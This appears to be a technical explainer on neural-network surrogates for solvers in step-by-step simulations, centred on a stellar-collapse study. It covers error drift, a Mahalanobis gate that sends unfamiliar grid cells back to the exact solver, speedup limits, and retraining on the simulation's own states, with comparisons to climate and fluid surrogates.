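In a simulation that advances in time steps, unlike in an evaluation of separate aircraft designs, a surrogate's output becomes part of its next input, so one bad prediction affects the next. An error moves the simulation slightly away from the states in the training data, which makes the surrogate less accurate, so the next error is usually larger. This process is called closed-loop drift.

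In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda measured closed-loop drift in a simulation of a collapsing star. They built a gate that detected unfamiliar states and kept the simulation from crashing. But the gate sent about 97% of grid cells to the original solver, so the simulation ran no faster.

### A network in place of the neutrino solver

The core of a massive star collapses when it can no longer support its own weight. Once it is as dense as an atomic nucleus, it stiffens and rebounds, which is called the bounce. Neutrinos usually pass straight through matter, but the core is so dense that they interact with it constantly. They carry away energy and change the electron fraction, the number of electrons per proton or neutron.

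At every time step, the reference method calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy, momentum and electrons in each grid cell. It uses Newton iteration, which starts from a guess, measures how badly the guess violates the equations, and corrects it until the mismatch is negligible. One call takes 0.34 milliseconds, more than any other physics routine in the code.

Thümmler and Kuroda replaced this solver with a network of 1.8 million parameters. They trained it on 2.74 million solver calls from the simulated collapse of a star with 9.6 times the mass of the Sun. The inputs include the cell's density, entropy and electron fraction, and 240 numbers describing the neutrinos. On held-out calls, the network predicted the electron fraction with an R² of 0.98.

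With the first version of the network, the simulation crashed after two steps because of errors in the predicted energy. In the logged solver calls, the energy of the matter never changed by more than 0.03%, and in 59% of them it didn't change at all. The network's error was about 5,500 times as large as the change it had to predict, and the step that recovers the density from the energy magnified that error. Thümmler and Kuroda therefore had the network predict the entropy and electron fraction, and computed the energy from these with the formulas that the solver already uses. The simulation then lasted 102 of the 53,203 steps that the collapse takes to reach the bounce.

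### How the loop left its training data

A slow drift in the electron fraction caused the remaining crash. Early in the collapse, the true value stays close to 0.443. The network's errors were tiny but mostly had the same sign, and over many steps they lowered the value to 0.384. Electrons supply much of the pressure that supports the core, so the simulated core contracted too fast.

As in the drag calculation for cars, errors with a consistent direction add up much faster than random ones, which partly cancel. In tests on data from after the bounce, the consistent part of the network's error was about a quarter of the average error. If the rest is independent from step to step, the consistent part dominates the total error after roughly 25 steps.

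Heuer and colleagues kept their climate simulations stable by adding noise to the training inputs, which teaches a network to tolerate random disturbances. Thümmler and Kuroda argue that random errors were the smaller problem in their simulation, so adding noise may help less there.

The network-driven simulation moved far outside the real data. The distances from the states it visited to their five nearest real states were 73 times larger than the distances between real states. Its entropy reached 62, while the highest value in the real data was 7.8.

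More data from real collapses did not help. A network trained on 2.3 million records from all parts of the star still crashed after about 100 steps, because no real collapse passes through the states that the loop visited. Limiting the electron fraction or the entropy to a sensible range did not delay the crash either, since the whole state had drifted.

Accuracy on stored data also did not predict which network would last longest. The 14 networks came from two families, one trained on a few cells and the other on the whole star. After allowing for family, the rank correlation between a network's error and the number of steps it lasted was −0.04. Without that adjustment, it was 0.73 (networks with larger errors tended to last longer) because of the difference between the families.

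Rounding differences can even determine whether a simulation survives. Thümmler and Kuroda ran the same network through two implementations whose outputs differed by less than one part in 10¹⁵. Each time they repeated the test, one simulation passed 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293. A single survival count is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### The Mahalanobis gate

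The gate measures how far a cell's state lies from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance, the same spread-adjusted distance that the cluster-distance grade for GRACE uses. If μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records the variance of each input and how the inputs vary together, the distance of a new input x is:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

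Suppose two inputs each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so high values of one usually occur with high values of the other. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because a high value of one input almost never occurs with a low value of the other in the training data.

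In the ungated simulation, 61% of the visited states were further out than 99% of the real data. The gate computes this distance for every cell at every step and sends cells above a threshold to the solver.

The detector finds large errors much more reliably than small ones. For errors above 0.03, the kind that crash a simulation, the AUC was 0.996. For errors above 0.001, which include the small ones that accumulate, it was 0.66. A cell with a small error usually looks ordinary, and it may take hundreds of such errors to noticeably change the star's simulated evolution.

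With the gate on, the simulation ran for more than 1,000 steps without crashing. The median deferral fraction was 96.8%. By contrast, in the climate model with compound parameterization, the gate rejected fewer than 1% of the emulator's outputs.

Thümmler and Kuroda attribute the high deferral fraction to drift, which pushes nearly all cells out of the training range. Their strongest evidence is a comparison of two networks. Without a gate, one lasted four times as many steps as the other. The gate deferred 98.1% of cells with the better network and 99.7% with the worse one. A more accurate detector, based on ensemble disagreement, still deferred 94%.

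Another possible explanation is that the gate flags many states whatever the network does, for example because the threshold is strict or the training data cover the starting state poorly. The deferral fraction was lowest during the start-up phase, when drift had had little time to build up, but it was still 77.3%. Running the simulation with the solver alone and counting the flagged states would show how much of the deferral comes from drift.

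### The cost of deferring

A gate saves time only if the network handles enough cells to make up for the cost of checking all of them. Let f be the share of the run time that the solver takes, and measure costs per cell in units of one solver call. The gate costs g for every cell. A fraction d of the cells then goes to the solver, at a cost of 1 each, and the rest go to the network, at a cost of r each. The average cost per cell is:

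g + d + (1 − d)r

The rest of the simulation takes as long as before, so the speedup is:

S = 1 / (1 − f + f · [g + d + (1 − d)r])

The gate breaks even when the average cost per cell equals 1, the cost of always using the solver. Solving for d gives the largest deferral fraction at which the gate does not lose time:

d = (1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

f does not affect this break-even point, only how much time the gate saves or loses. If g is larger than 1 − r, the gate loses time even when it defers nothing.

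In the collapse simulation, r was 0.17 and g was 0.391, so the break-even deferral was 0.53. The gate was slow because Σ⁻¹ is a 249 × 249 matrix, which requires about 62,000 multiplications per cell. At a deferral of 0.968, a cell took as long as 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.005 = 1.36 solver calls on average. Before the bounce, the solver took 11.9% of the run time on the processor that limited the overall speed, so the speedup was 0.96, a slight slowdown. After the bounce, its share was 16.9% and the speedup was 0.94. Thümmler and Kuroda calculated these speedups from the formula, using measured timings.

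They also measured two versions of the gate that need less compute. The last column shows the formula's result before the bounce if each version defers the same 96.8% of cells.

| Gate | Cost g | Break-even deferral | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, as used in the simulation | 0.391 | 53% | 0.96 |
| Full matrix, faster compiler settings | 0.153 | 82% | 0.99 |
| Variances only, correlations ignored | 0.016 | 98% | 1.001 |

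The gate that needs the least compute would give a speedup of about 0.1%, less than the variation between repeated timings. It also loses the main advantage of the Mahalanobis distance, because it would assign the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same distance.

Thümmler and Kuroda first estimated g with a separate test program, which gave 0.031, less than a tenth of its value in the real simulation. The test program used faster compiler settings, left out one step, and did not have to share fast memory with the rest of the simulation code.

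Even a perfect surrogate that took no time would have saved little. With g, d and r all zero, the formula becomes 1/(1 − f), a limit known as Amdahl's law, which gives a speedup of at most 1.14 before the bounce and 1.20 after it. Early in the project, Thümmler and Kuroda had treated the solver's time per call as its share of the run time, and expected a speedup of up to 2.7. After the bounce, the simulation ran only as fast with an ungated network as with the solver, although the network was 5.8 times faster per call. Uneven division of work among the processors probably wasted more time. Thümmler and Kuroda estimate that correcting it would speed up the simulation by a factor of 1.13 to 1.40 after the bounce.

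### Retraining on the loop's own states

If drift takes the simulation to states that no real collapse contains, training data for those states can only come from the loop itself. The standard method is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes for machines that learn by copying an expert. In the stellar simulation the solver is the expert:

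1. The simulation runs with the network in place of the solver.
2. The program saves the states that the network receives.
3. The solver computes the correct output for each saved state.
4. The network trains on the original data and the new examples together.
5. The cycle repeats with the retrained network.

This is the loop from detection to new data described at the start, except that the network's own run, rather than a detector, determines the inputs.

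For the phase before the bounce, Thümmler and Kuroda started with the network that survived 102 steps. Over four rounds, its successors survived 150, 116, 286 and 163 steps. They then kept the best network so far instead of the latest one and gave recently visited states more weight, which raised survival to 557 steps. This is more than five times the original 102 steps, but only about 1% of the way to the bounce.

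About 7,000 of the first 78,000 states came from the last moments before a crash and contained, or nearly contained, invalid numbers. Networks crashed at step 2 when their training data included these states. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) describes a similar precaution in training a network to control a plasma. The program stops a training run once the electric energy passes a limit, so the network learns from states it can still recover from.

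A second change was a training penalty that discouraged the output from changing strongly when the fed-back inputs changed slightly. If an error in the input produces a smaller error in the output, the error shrinks with each pass instead of growing. With this penalty and the new data, one run lasted 2,625 steps. But when Thümmler and Kuroda trained the same design five more times, the networks lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps, with a median of 1,086.

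After the bounce, the same data collection made every network worse. Retraining cut the average number of steps that five networks survived from 64 to 6. The electron fraction swung between its lower and upper limits within two or three steps. Thümmler and Kuroda suspect that the new states, which came from short and already unstable runs, led the network to correct those unusual points at the expense of good behaviour near the real data.

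The amount of self-generated data may also matter. The training set grew from 2.3 million records to about 3.5 million, so roughly a third of it was new. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) varied the weight of such data for surrogates of a chemical reaction, a gas flow and a bouncing ball. Errors were lowest at a weight of 10%. Training only on self-generated states made them 3 to 9 times larger, while leaving those states out raised them by 5 to 31%. The simulations differ too much to apply the 10% figure to a star, but a smaller share of new data would be an obvious next test.

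### A run that did not crash and was still wrong

A run can finish without crashing and still be inaccurate. Thümmler and Kuroda compared a gated run with a solver-only run from the same pre-bounce state. Over 6,000 steps, the gate sent 99.88% of cell updates to the solver, and the run did not crash. The error in the central density stayed below 0.2% for about 600 steps, then grew linearly to −19.9%.

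The network handled only about one update in 800, but the solver could not undo the network's errors, because it calculates the correct change from whatever state it receives, even if that state is already wrong. The errors were also small and accumulating, a kind the gate detects poorly. At the measured rate, the density error would reach −100% after about 28,000 steps, roughly halfway to the bounce, so it cannot keep growing linearly for the whole collapse. It is unknown whether the error would level off or end in a crash.

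Other ways of keeping the simulation running had similar results. When the program solved the radiation equations exactly at only every fifth, tenth or twentieth step, the simulation reached the end of its test period after the bounce, but the central density was too low by a factor of more than 100 million. When the program instead left the state unchanged in cells where the true change was negligible, the simulation matched the true central density to six digits for 12,000 steps. That saved no work, because the network would have replaced the solver in those same cells.

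Climate models can also run stably and still be inaccurate. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 networks to replace detailed storm simulations inside a coarse climate model. They used six designs, several inspired by the winners of a public competition, with five training setups and three random seeds. All the designs could run stably, which had been hard to achieve before, but they had nearly the same errors, including too little water vapour in the tropics.

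A gate can also prevent a crash but make the result worse than using no network. In *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) used a network to correct a coarse climate model. When the network also corrected the winds, the simulation crashed after 38 days. They then tried detectors that switch the correction off for unfamiliar columns of air. The first flagged any column with an input below the lowest or above the highest value in the training data, which was 36% of columns. The simulation then lasted the full year, but its temperature error was 5.15 K, against 2.09 K for the uncorrected coarse model.

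The second detector drew a tighter boundary around the training data by comparing each column with selected training examples. It flagged 40–51% of columns and cut the temperature error to between 1.5 and 1.6 K. The box detector had flagged almost as many columns, so the difference in error came mostly from which columns each detector flagged.

### How far one star and one code generalise

All the timings and the tests inside a running simulation come from one code, one star and one type of computer. The best-supported part of the explanation is that the network's errors tend to go in the same direction. Thümmler and Kuroda applied the network, without retraining, to data from six other stars with 12 to 40 times the mass of the Sun. In these stars, the consistent part of the error in the electron fraction was 60–85% of the average error, compared with 60% in the original star.

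The solver's share of the run time is specific to this code. Giving each processor eight times as many cells raised that share only from 7.5% to 11.3% of the average run time. Graphics processors could make the gate much faster, but Thümmler and Kuroda estimate that even a gate that took no time would gain only 0.2–0.3% at the deferral fractions they measured. They consider a reorganised version of the exact solver more promising. They cite a 2020 solver for the same physics, which ran up to 100 times faster on a graphics processor than on a single processor core.

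In *A Hybrid Neural Network Emulator for M1 Neutrino Reaction Rates* (2026), Qiu, Radice and colleagues had much better results in a closely related simulation of two neutron stars colliding. Their network calculates how strongly matter emits and absorbs neutrinos, which took 70% of the computing time in the original code. They replaced only the slowest integrals with the network and kept the fast ones exact. They used no gate, and the simulation ran 2.16 times faster.

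They compared a full simulation that used the network with one that used the original calculation. Neutrino brightness differed by about 5%. The run with the network ejected 10% more mass, with an average electron fraction of 0.336 instead of 0.348. They conclude that the network's errors do not build up into a significant bias in the composition of the ejected matter. The evidence is one pair of runs, with two stars of equal mass and only the model of dense matter used in training.

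Two features of this surrogate probably help. First, its eight inputs depend on only three independent quantities, so 1.4 million training points can cover the whole range of conditions fairly densely, whereas the collapse network also receives 240 numbers about the neutrinos. Second, the surrogate predicts reaction rates, which an exact solver uses to update the state. An error in a rate therefore changes how fast the matter moves toward balance with the neutrinos, rather than going directly into the state as an error in the collapse network does.

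### When a gate would pay

According to the speedup formula, a gated surrogate saves much time only if it replaces a large share of the run time, the network and the gate are much faster than the solver, and most inputs stay in the training range. In the neutron-star simulation, f is 0.70 and the faster calculation takes 0.115 times as long as the original. Without a gate, the formula gives a speedup of 2.65, somewhat above the measured 2.16. If a gate took as long as the faster calculation and deferred 10% of cells, the speedup would fall to 1.92. At a deferral of 87%, there would be no speedup.

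Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, built a gate that does save time in a closed loop. Their surrogates advance the solution of a differential equation step by step, and the program inserts each prediction into the equation to see how far it is from being satisfied. The size of the mismatch, divided by the size of the solution, is the residual R. The score η at step t is a moving average:

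η(t) = a · R(t) + (1 − a) · η(t − 1)

With a = 0.1, a single spike has little effect on the score, but a small residual that persists raises it step after step. When the score exceeds a threshold, the solver runs for a fixed number of steps, for example 10, before the surrogate resumes. In a test on a one-dimensional flow, the moving average had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error, compared with 0.744 for the mismatch alone.

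This gate responds to sustained errors, which the Mahalanobis gate mostly misses, but its moving average levels off when the residual is steady. The true error also levels off in the equations Roy and colleagues tested, because their solutions gradually damp old errors. In the stellar collapse the errors kept adding up, so the average would level off while the true error kept growing. The check would probably also take relatively more computing time there, because the solver averages only 0.4 to 2.3 Newton iterations per cell and each iteration includes measuring the mismatch.

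For a two-dimensional fluid flow, the solver alone took 1,488 seconds and the gated run took 817. The surrogate needs less than a second for the whole calculation, so these times imply that the solver still advanced the flow for about 55% of the steps. Gating saves time even at this high deferral fraction because the gate and the surrogate take almost no time compared with the solver. For a one-dimensional flow, the gated run was slower, taking 0.22 seconds compared with 0.15 for the solver alone.

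Lakshmanan and Chopra avoid most of the feedback by predicting far ahead in a single jump. Their detector compares one jump with two jumps of half the length, which should give the same result. They set the threshold so that the solver recalculates the 25% of cases where the two results differ most. This cut the average error by 43–52% and left a speedup of about 3. Deferring a quarter of the cases limits the speedup to 4, however fast the network is. For balls with unfamiliar bounciness and gravity, however, the detector's AUC at one prediction length fell to 0.44, worse than chance, because the surrogate miscounted the collisions with the walls.

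| Simulation | Run time the surrogate could replace | Share sent to the solver | Speed compared with the solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar collapse, before the bounce | 12% | 97% | 0.96 (calculated) |
| Colliding neutron stars | 70% | no gate | 2.16 |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | all | about 55% | 1.8 |
| Chemical reaction, gas flow and bouncing ball | all | 25% | about 3 |

A gate can be worth using even when it saves no time. In the climate models of Sanford and colleagues and Heuer and colleagues, the conventional calculation runs for every column anyway, so deferring many columns to it adds no solver calls. The network is used to improve accuracy, and the gate applies it only to the columns where it is likely to help.

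The speedup formula also leaves out the time spent on data and training. Dividing that time by the time saved per run gives the number of runs needed to recover it. In *Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (2026), a surrogate for simulating very thin gases shortened each run from 665 to 543 seconds, a speedup of 1.22, which is close to the limit for the stellar code. Data and training took 3,172 seconds, so the surrogate starts to save time after about 26 runs. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) notes that a surrogate trained on 1,000 solver runs needs at least about 1,000 uses to save time overall, however fast it is. A surrogate with a speedup below 1, as in the gated stellar collapse, never saves time.
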